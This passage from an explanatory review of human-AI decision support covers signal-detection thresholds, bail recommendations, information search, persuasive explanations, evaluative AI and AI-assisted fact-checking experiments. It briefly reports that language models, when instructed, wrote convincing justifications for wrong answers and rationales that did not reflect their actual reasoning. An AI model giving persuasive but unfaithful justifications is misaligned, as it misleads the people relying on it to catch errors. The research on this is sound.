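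The two wordings also differ in how much they state. When the model predicts little risk of violence, the advice condition shows an explicit message to send medical help, while the flag condition shows nothing. A participant who understands the system knows that a missing flag means low predicted risk. Others may not notice that the flag is missing, or may think the model had no output for that call. Part of the difference between advice and flags may therefore come from what participants saw on calls the model rated low-risk.

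### Separating skill from the evidence threshold

Signal detection theory can describe how a recommendation changes decisions even when accuracy stays the same. In this theory, each case gives the person some amount of evidence for "yes". Cases where the right answer is yes give more evidence on average than cases where it is no, but the two groups overlap. The person says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Errors depend partly on how far apart the two groups are, which reflects skill, and partly on where the person sets the threshold.

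Both quantities follow from two observable rates. The hit rate H is the share of true cases in which the person says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the other cases in which the person says yes. Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and higher rates have higher values. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion c measures how much evidence they require before calling a case true. It is zero when the share of true cases they miss equals the share of other cases on which they raise a false alarm, positive when their threshold is higher than that, and negative when it is lower.

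Suppose two radiologists each read 100 head scans, half of which show a bleed.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Z(H) | 0.524 | 0.842 |
| Z(F) | −0.842 | −0.524 |
| d′ | 1.366 | 1.366 |
| c | 0.159 | −0.159 |
| Missed bleeds | 15 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The two readers are equally skilled and equally accurate, but their thresholds lie on opposite sides of zero. A patient with a bleed would be better off with reader B, a difference that an evaluation of accuracy alone would not detect.

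The two readers are equally accurate only if half of the scans show a bleed. In the sample of emergency patients with head injuries described earlier, the share was 14.4%. On 1,000 such scans, reader A would miss about 43 bleeds and raise 171 false alarms, and reader B would miss about 29 and raise 257. Reader A would be more accurate, at 78.6% against 71.4%, but reader B would still do less harm if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

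The theory also gives the best threshold for a person with a given level of skill:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − prevalence)/prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

This is the earlier rule for p*, stated in terms of evidence instead of probability. With 14.4% prevalence and misses 19 times as bad as false alarms, the best c for both readers is about −0.85. Both readers, even the more lenient reader B, require too much evidence before they report a bleed. Whether a change in c is an improvement therefore depends on where the best threshold lies, given the costs and prevalence.

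### Thresholds with and without a recommendation

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI support. In each of 20 trials, their 290 participants saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present among them. Participants received feedback only in the first ten trials. The researchers prepared the AI support in advance from GPT-4 outputs and set it to be right 70% of the time.

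Participants worked in one of five conditions. A control group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had the hypothesis-driven design, in which people explored the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

| Condition | Change in c compared with no AI |
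|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant, p = 0.137) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions. But all three groups with a recommendation had significantly lower thresholds than the control group, so they said yes on less evidence. The threshold also fell significantly between the first ten trials and the last ten in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling present themes from absent ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. However, the study only compared lay people with different levels of knowledge, so it is weak evidence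 about radiologists or forensic analysts.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because measures of accuracy do not reveal it. They are concerned with tasks such as identifying a suspect from digital files, where a lower threshold means more false accusations. In their own task, though, the baseline threshold was strongly conservative (c = 1.16). Someone with that threshold and a d′ of 1 would find only about 25% of the themes that are present and wrongly accept about 5% of absent ones. If themes are present half the time and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is zero, and lowering c by 0.19 would raise accuracy slightly, from about 60% to 62%. The shift is a bias only if the original threshold was better, which it probably wasn't in this task.

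It is also uncertain whether the hypothesis-driven design leaves the threshold unchanged. The design's estimated effect is −0.09 with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.03. This interval includes both zero and −0.19, the effect of a recommendation alone, so the lack of a significant difference from the control group does not show that the design has no effect. Benk and Miller compared each design with the control group but did not report a direct test between the hypothesis-driven design and the recommendation designs.

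A lower c may not mean that people lowered their standards of evidence, because the formula uses final answers, and some of those may be copied from the AI. Take the same person with a c of 1.16 and a d′ of 1, and suppose that the AI is right on 70% of both kinds of puzzle. If this person copied the AI on a random tenth of trials and applied their usual standard on the rest, their measured c would fall to about 0.99, a drop almost as large as the whole effect of a bare recommendation. To tell copying from a changed standard, researchers would have to examine the answers separately for cases in which the AI suggested yes and cases in which it suggested no.

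The clearest practical difference was in time. Participants took 28.9 seconds per decision with a bare recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven design, two thirds longer with no measurable gain in accuracy. The longer inspection may have been useful practice, since that group's sensitivity improved most between the two halves of the experiment. An organisation that only wanted to process the same cases faster would still have reason to prefer the recommendation.

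### The cost of going against advice

A recommendation can also change the consequences of an error for the person who makes it. If a released defendant commits a new crime, the judge may face harsher criticism for having gone against a risk tool's advice than for having followed it. A judge who expects this may change a decision without changing their view of the defendant.

The threshold formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge considers it four times as bad to release someone who goes on to commit a crime as to detain someone who would not have done so. The judge should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose a tool recommends release, which makes a release that goes wrong half as bad for the judge, who can point to the tool. The threshold for detention rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A judge who estimates a defendant's risk at 25% would then release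 the defendant, but would have detained them without the recommendation, even though the estimate is the same in both cases. If a recommendation to detain instead makes a release that goes wrong twice as bad for the judge, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 8), or 11%.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithmic recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient. Albright suggests that they protected judges from blame if a released defendant was arrested again. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the idea more generally. In the model, the recommendation acts as a default that people are reluctant to depart from, so they follow it more than its information justifies. A designer can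 therefore sometimes improve decisions by withholding a recommendation.

Fear of blame could explain part of the difference between advice and flags. A clinician who sends medical help after being advised to call the police has gone against an instruction, rather than just judging a risk as they would after a flag for violence. But advice also strongly affected participants in the crisis-call experiment, who were answering an online survey about fictitious callers and had little to fear from a mistake, so blame cannot be the whole explanation. Fear of blame probably matters more where a supervisor, journalist or court may later compare the decision with the recommendation. It is a separate empirical question whether they judge people more harshly for overriding an AI.

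### Advice that ends the search for information

People who use an AI system can often gather more information before they decide. A doctor can order another test, and a lender can ask for another document. The system's advice affects how much more they gather. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model this process mathematically. A decision maker starts with some beliefs, receives advice at no cost, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. The decision maker is perfectly rational, understands exactly how reliable the advice is, and has no tendency to defer to it.

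The important assumption is that gathering information takes effort. In the version with the most common measure of that effort, its cost equals the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ (probability of each state × log of that probability)

Chen and colleagues distinguish the quality of the final decision, meaning the expected payoff of the action taken, from that payoff minus the effort involved. The decision maker cares about the payoff minus the effort, although a patient or an employer usually sees only the quality of the decision.

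In the paper's central example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition may be mild, severe, or one that treatment would make worse. Treatment has a payoff of 1 if the condition is mild, 3 if it is severe, and -3 if treatment is harmful. Not treating has a payoff of 0. Of 100 such patients, 30 have the mild condition, 10 have the severe one, and treatment would harm the other 60.

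Without AI, treating everyone would do more harm than good, but investigating is worth the effort. The doctor's decisions after investigating produce a benefit of about 36.4 units per 100 patients. Subtracting 24.4 units for the effort leaves a net benefit of 12.0. Now suppose an AI system identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those ten patients, for a benefit of 30 units. Investigating the other 90 further could yield at most the small benefit of treating a mild condition, which no longer justifies the effort, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of them.

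| Per 100 patients | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the decisions | 36.4 | 30.0 |
| Cost of investigating | 24.4 | 0 |
| Net value to the doctor | 12.0 | 30.0 |

The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, even though the AI made no mistakes and the doctor reasoned perfectly. The doctor benefits by saving effort, but patients as a group are worse off because those with a mild condition who would have been treated after an investigation now go untreated. This is not overreliance as defined earlier, since the doctor never follows a wrong answer.

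Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states, advice never lowers the expected quality of a rational person's decisions, whatever the actions and payoffs, as long as the cost of information has the general form they assume. If the only question is whether a scan shows a bleed, this mechanism does no harm. It can do harm when the same scan might also show a fracture or a tumour, and an answer about the bleed makes looking for the others less worthwhile.

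Advice can also redirect attention without ending the search. In another example, a person sorts cases into three urgent categories, each worth 30 points when correctly identified, and a routine category worth 5. The AI's advice often makes the routine category seem more likely, so the person gives it attention that would have gone to telling the urgent categories apart. This lowers decision quality by only about 0.6%. The examples show that such losses are possible, but not how common or large they are in practice. Redirected attention may also help, as it seems to have done in the Colorado child welfare trial, where the risk score apparently freed workers to focus on the new allegation.

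The model applies to every kind of AI signal. A flag on the severe cases would have stopped the doctor's investigation, as the recommendation to treat them did. Removing the recommendation therefore does not solve the problem if the remaining signal still makes further investigation seem pointless. Chen and colleagues advise organisations to keep track of follow-up tests, record reviews and other checks as well as final decisions. They also prove that improving advice can make decisions worse at first, because the advice may discourage investigation before it is good enough to replace it. Making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions for the same reason.

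### Explanations that persuade

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that people can check it. An explanation helps people do this only if it is less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong recommendations, people follow both more often, and the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested written explanations in a real competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 of the entries. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The model generated both the recommendation and the rationale as plausible text, so the rationale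 was not a record of how the model had reached its recommendation.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without it. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts, seeing its rationale made no significant difference to how often they followed it. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when they saw a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to override the AI. They may already have had doubts, so this does not show that closer reading causes overrides.

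More compliance did not lead to better decisions. In a conference version of their study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that both AI groups did better than screeners without AI, but that rationales did not improve decisions further. A 2026 version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. According to the passages Wright quotes, screeners made fewer correct overrides because they relied on the rationale instead of checking for themselves. If so, the advice ended their search for information. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but it does not measure which projects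 would have succeeded.

These results also suggest that recommendations don't always lower the evidence threshold. If "yes" means advancing an entry, the AI raised the threshold, since screeners passed fewer entries. In the word puzzles, people with a recommendation said yes more often. Both results are consistent with a recommendation moving people's answers towards the AI's own mix of yes and no. If so, whether people say yes more or less often depends on how strict the AI is compared with them, and a designer can change the direction by adjusting the AI's threshold.

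An explanation can have a large effect, good or bad, on people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, ten of which the AI classified correctly. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early model that could process images.

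| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points in the first case and took away another 6.5 in the second. At those rates, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so average accuracy was higher with explanations, although the overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

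Members of the public averaged 75.8% with the AI's help, but would have scored 83.3% by copying its every prediction. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the written explanations raised reliance that was too low, but there is little sign that they helped people choose when to rely on the AI. Participants trusted the text even when dermatologists had rated it as poor. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary by MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), also reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

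The errors were hard for a lay person to spot because the explanations rarely contained made-up details. In one case the AI labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. According to the written explanation, the mole's two halves did not match, which is a warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would know that some harmless moles look like this too, but a lay person who checked the explanation against the photograph would see the mismatch and take it as confirmation.

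Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they had to name the skin condition themselves. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise, and medical students did rely on the AI more in the same task. But the physicians were so rarely right on their own that wrong predictions had little room to lower their accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would resist wrong advice on cases they normally get right, which is where such advice misled the radiologists reading mammograms.

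The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who better judges their own uncertainty can refer the right patients to a dermatologist, even if their first diagnosis is no more accurate.

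## Showing evidence without a verdict

The written explanations in the skin cancer experiment supported whatever answer the AI had given. The hypothesis-driven design, which Benk and Miller tested with word puzzles, instead shows evidence about the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. Miller (2023) proposed this design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and called the framework evaluative AI.

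Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you points for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and hardly ever offers an opinion. In a survey at one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The respondents had not tried to make a decision with either friend, though, and Miller expects people to avoid the extra work Prudence demands.

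### How hypothesis-driven support works

Miller's main example is a tool that helps a doctor choose among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion, using a close-up image and some facts about the patient.

1. The tool filters out unlikely diagnoses and highlights the rest without marking one as the best. In the example, three remain: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch due to sun damage).
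2. The doctor picks a hypothesis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The tool shows the evidence on both sides. The lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
4. The doctor examines other hypotheses in the same way, compares them, adds any knowledge the tool lacks, and decides.

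These steps follow a theory that experts use intuition to reach a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A tool that shows evidence against the doctor's favoured diagnosis would encourage that habit.

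A system that recommends and explains gives less help of this kind. If it displays "melanoma" with reasons, the doctor learns why the model chose melanoma and perhaps why it rejected the alternatives. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma is not shown what supports that diagnosis. The doctor must also work out why the model gave its answer, as well as what the lesion is. Many people do not study explanations closely enough to do this, and the recommendation has already fixed their attention on one option. Miller thinks that delaying the recommendation only partly helps, since the explanation still concerns the machine's choice.

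Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. Recommendations may be better when decisions are urgent, trivial or very frequent. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, makes a similar distinction. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that the tool does not establish how much each outcome matters to those affected.

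### Evidence can steer people too

An obvious objection is that the choice of evidence can influence the decision as much as a verdict would. If the tool in Miller's example filters out the correct diagnosis in the first step, a doctor who trusts the short list may never consider it.

The evidence itself can also contain a verdict. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a hypothesis-driven system around a quantity called the weight of evidence:

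weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability of the feature if it is false)

Each weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem. A ratio of 9 gives a weight of about 2.2, a ratio of 1/9 gives −2.2, and a feature equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true gives zero. The weights of separate features add up to a total for each hypothesis. If all the hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the model predicts the one with the highest total. Anyone who adds up the weights on the screen can therefore recover the verdict that the designer left out. Adding the weights also double counts overlapping features.

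People can give some features less weight than the model does. Le and colleagues mention a doctor who ignores dense hair around a skin lesion because it has no bearing on the diagnosis. But in one of their test cases, participants judged whether a house had a low, medium or high price. All the evidence on "medium" was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high", and nothing on the screen could have revealed the mistake.

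Evidence is useful only if it changes some people's minds. But, as with explanations, it should sway people less when it points to the wrong answer.

### Tests with house prices, incomes and news

The most favourable test is by Le and colleagues, including Miller. In the main experiment, they asked 302 people without special expertise to judge the prices of 12 houses from six features, such as age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence on it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw the evidence on all three price levels but no prediction.

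| Participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score | Minutes for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 | 17.9 |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and the truth, so lower is better. The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better score than the others and took no longer. Le and colleagues did not measure workload.

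The result depends on how often the model was wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that it was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Compared with showing the prediction, the hypothesis-driven display lowered agreement with the model by about 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and by about 7 when it was right. At these rates, showing the prediction would be better once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction had found the right price level.

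*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from showing evidence without a verdict. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, including age, education, height and whether the person ate meat. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right in 15 of the 20 cases in the pool. In the evaluative AI group, people clicked buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income.

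| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst score, not far from the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. However, the differences in accuracy and workload could be due to chance, and four estimates per person give a noisy measure of accuracy. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it. In the evaluative AI group, 63% opened the evidence in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. The evidence seems to have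 replaced some of the evaluative AI group's own thinking, which is the opposite of what Miller intended.

The task gave the design little chance to work. With only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so there are no further hypotheses to explore. Participants already knew whether a person ate meat, for example, and the tool added only the weight a model gave that fact, which they had no way to check. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) comes closer to Miller's proposal. It presents a working tool that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz notes that the tool had not been tested empirically.

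A third experiment varied the AI's accuracy directly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's output and then gave a final answer. The AI took one of three roles:

- The recommender named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely.
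- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's first answer, even if the AI agreed with it, and pointed to an alternative.

Judging by pilot studies, people working alone would have been right about 80% of the time. When the AI was right on 90% of the items, participants' final decisions were significantly more accurate with the recommender than with the analyser or the devil's advocate. When the AI was right on 65%, their decisions were most accurate with the analyser, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate. The analyser did reduce overreliance compared with the recommender. The devil's advocate demanded more mental effort than the analyser when the AI was accurate, and participants were reluctant to keep using it at either level of AI accuracy. Ma and colleagues present the accuracy scores only in charts and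 do not report decision times.

The experiment was small, with a little over 20 people in each of its six groups, but its results fit the calculation from the house prices. A recommendation is hard to beat when the AI is usually right, and evidence is more likely to beat it when the AI is often wrong.

### The DeepMind fact-checking study

In all three experiments, the evidence was information the participants could already see, with a model's weights attached. A web search can supply facts the person didn't have. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of evidence at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from responses to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and a majority of three trained fact-checkers determined the correct label for each.

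The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old, to act as an AI rater. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied, and rated each claim and then the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common rating as the AI's answer and the share of the remaining runs that gave this rating as its confidence, which could range from 0.5 to 1.

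Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unassisted people recruited online averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without assistance. A second saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its judgements or its confidence. The tenth saw a "debate" between two full AI outputs, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

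| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. The paper's text repeatedly gives unassisted people's overall accuracy as 67.3%, but a chart caption gives 69.3%. Only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong AI answers.

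Showing people evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not measurably change their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements helped more when the AI was right but caused substantial overreliance when it was wrong. At these rates, adding them would be better than showing evidence alone only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. That is close to the figure for house prices, though the two tasks have little else in common. This AI was right far more often than that on the sentences where it was confident, but on those it was also more accurate than people, so their help would have added little.

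Evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the search results and quotations may still have been sound. An AI can find the right web page and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who reads the quotation can draw a better one. The house-price evidence didn't allow this, because the model's prediction followed directly from the weights. When the prediction was wrong, the weights were misleading too.

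The advantage of evidence over no assistance was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with one control group, which makes a single result of this size less convincing. Evidence was also significantly better than judgements shown with confidence and the debate, which scored 64.9%, but not significantly better than the other six kinds of assistance. Search results alone scored 68.7%, so the selection of quotations seems to have mattered.

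In additional groups, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, people shown evidence were right 72.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 68.9% for people without assistance. Even with the bonus, people still followed wrong judgements in the fuller display. Every form of assistance made people slower. Search results alone took the longest, probably because people had to read through them to find anything useful. Jain and colleagues did not measure workload.

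### Routing by confidence and the effect of practice

Evidence was only one part of the system. The other was a rule that accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the remaining 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. With unassisted people rating the rest, overall accuracy was

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%

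This is higher than the AI's 87.7%, even though the people in the system were less accurate than the AI on average. In a further round, 264 people rated low-confidence sentences using search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The evidence may not account for all of that last improvement. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped. They also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on the same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

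A later wave shows how much practice could matter. It had about 471 people in each of four conditions, all from the same pool, which by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without assistance, individuals were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 67.3% before. Showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The full display of evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

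| Who rated the low-confidence sentences in the later wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People without assistance | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with the full AI output | 88.9% |

Routing therefore remained useful even when evidence no longer helped. With the full output, the combined system was still more accurate than the AI alone, because people did better on the sentences the AI was unsure about. A more accurate AI rater might leave few or no sentences that people rate better, and routing works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates where it makes errors.

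The later wave also suggests that evidence selected by the AI helped inexperienced people mainly because they would have searched badly themselves. Once they could search well, the AI's selection helped them little, but its judgements could still mislead them.

### Evidence for checking an AI's answer

Many products show an answer with evidence beside it so that the user can check the answer. This is a predict-and-override design, but the choice of evidence still affects how well people catch mistakes. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with an AI tool that extracts facts from documents. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, checked 15 answers about three science news articles on threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording,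 and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kinds of errors people made differed greatly. Given that 30% of the answers were wrong, the accuracy and acceptance rates imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with retrieved paragraphs and only 41% with an explanation. By the same calculation, they wrongly rejected about 9%, 16% and 2% of the correct answers, respectively.

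The three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (a signal detection d′ of about 1.8 to 2.0), but people who read explanations needed much more evidence before they called an answer wrong. These are rough calculations from group averages, but the pattern resembles the one in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

In this experiment, Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model that had actually checked the answers might have done better. The result is still relevant to products that generate explanations to support answers they have already given.

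For simple answers, such as the location of a study, the three kinds of support led to similar accuracy. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as its main finding, people did best with the full text. They were significantly more accurate with it than with explanations, but the difference between the full text and retrieved paragraphs could have been due to chance. A retrieved paragraph can be accurate and easy to check but omit the sentence that would show the answer to be wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when they could not find enough support for it in the paragraphs, which would explain why they rejected so many correct ones.

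Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI fact-checker. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

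In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. Their own participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who had no written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the documents.

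Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Since half of the verdicts were wrong, they made the appropriate choice about 69% of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Because every group had access to evidence, the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved these choices. Warren and colleagues did not measure each group's workload or time spent per claim.

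The researchers had also removed the names of the sources to keep participants from relying on familiar ones, and many participants complained that this made the evidence hard to trust. Some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A quotation lets readers check what a source says, but they also need to know who wrote the source and whether that author is reliable.

Evidence is therefore most likely to help when people can check it independently of the AI's conclusion, when it includes what they need to settle the question, and when the errors it prevents justify the reading time. The last condition depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took 7.6 seconds longer per answer with retrieved paragraphs than with explanations, or about 13 minutes longer per 100 answers. If 30 of those answers were wrong, people would catch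 about 12 more errors with the paragraphs, spending roughly one extra minute for each. If only three were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would catch about one more error in the same 13 minutes and reject about 14 more correct answers. That could still be worthwhile for a drug dose or a legal citation, but hardly for a list of study locations.

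## Directing attention and projecting consequences without naming an action

Evidence for and against a diagnosis helps a person decide what is true. Other information-only systems don't name an action either. They show a person where or when to look, or how a situation is likely to develop under each option the person is considering. On the head CT, software that directs attention might display four of the thirty cross-sections, or interrupt the radiologist when a suspicious scan arrives. Software that projects consequences might estimate how likely the bleed is to grow if the team waits six hours, and how likely an operation tonight is to cause harm.

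### Where to look

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that directs pathologists to the regions of a tissue image that might contain a tumour. It doesn't show whether the model classified a region as tumour or how confident the model was. Its designers set the threshold for high sensitivity rather than high accuracy, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image has no tumour either.

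Suppose 20% of images contain a tumour, and the pathologist recognises any tumour that appears in a suggested region. If the suggestions cover the tumour in 99% of the images that have one, the chance of a tumour after a fruitless search is

0.20 × 0.01 / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80) = 0.25%

If they cover it in only 90% of those images, the chance is 2.4%, almost ten times as high. High sensitivity means more harmless regions to inspect, but a specialist can dismiss them quickly. The design would suit a beginner less well because its safety depends on the viewer recognising a tumour without being told it is one.

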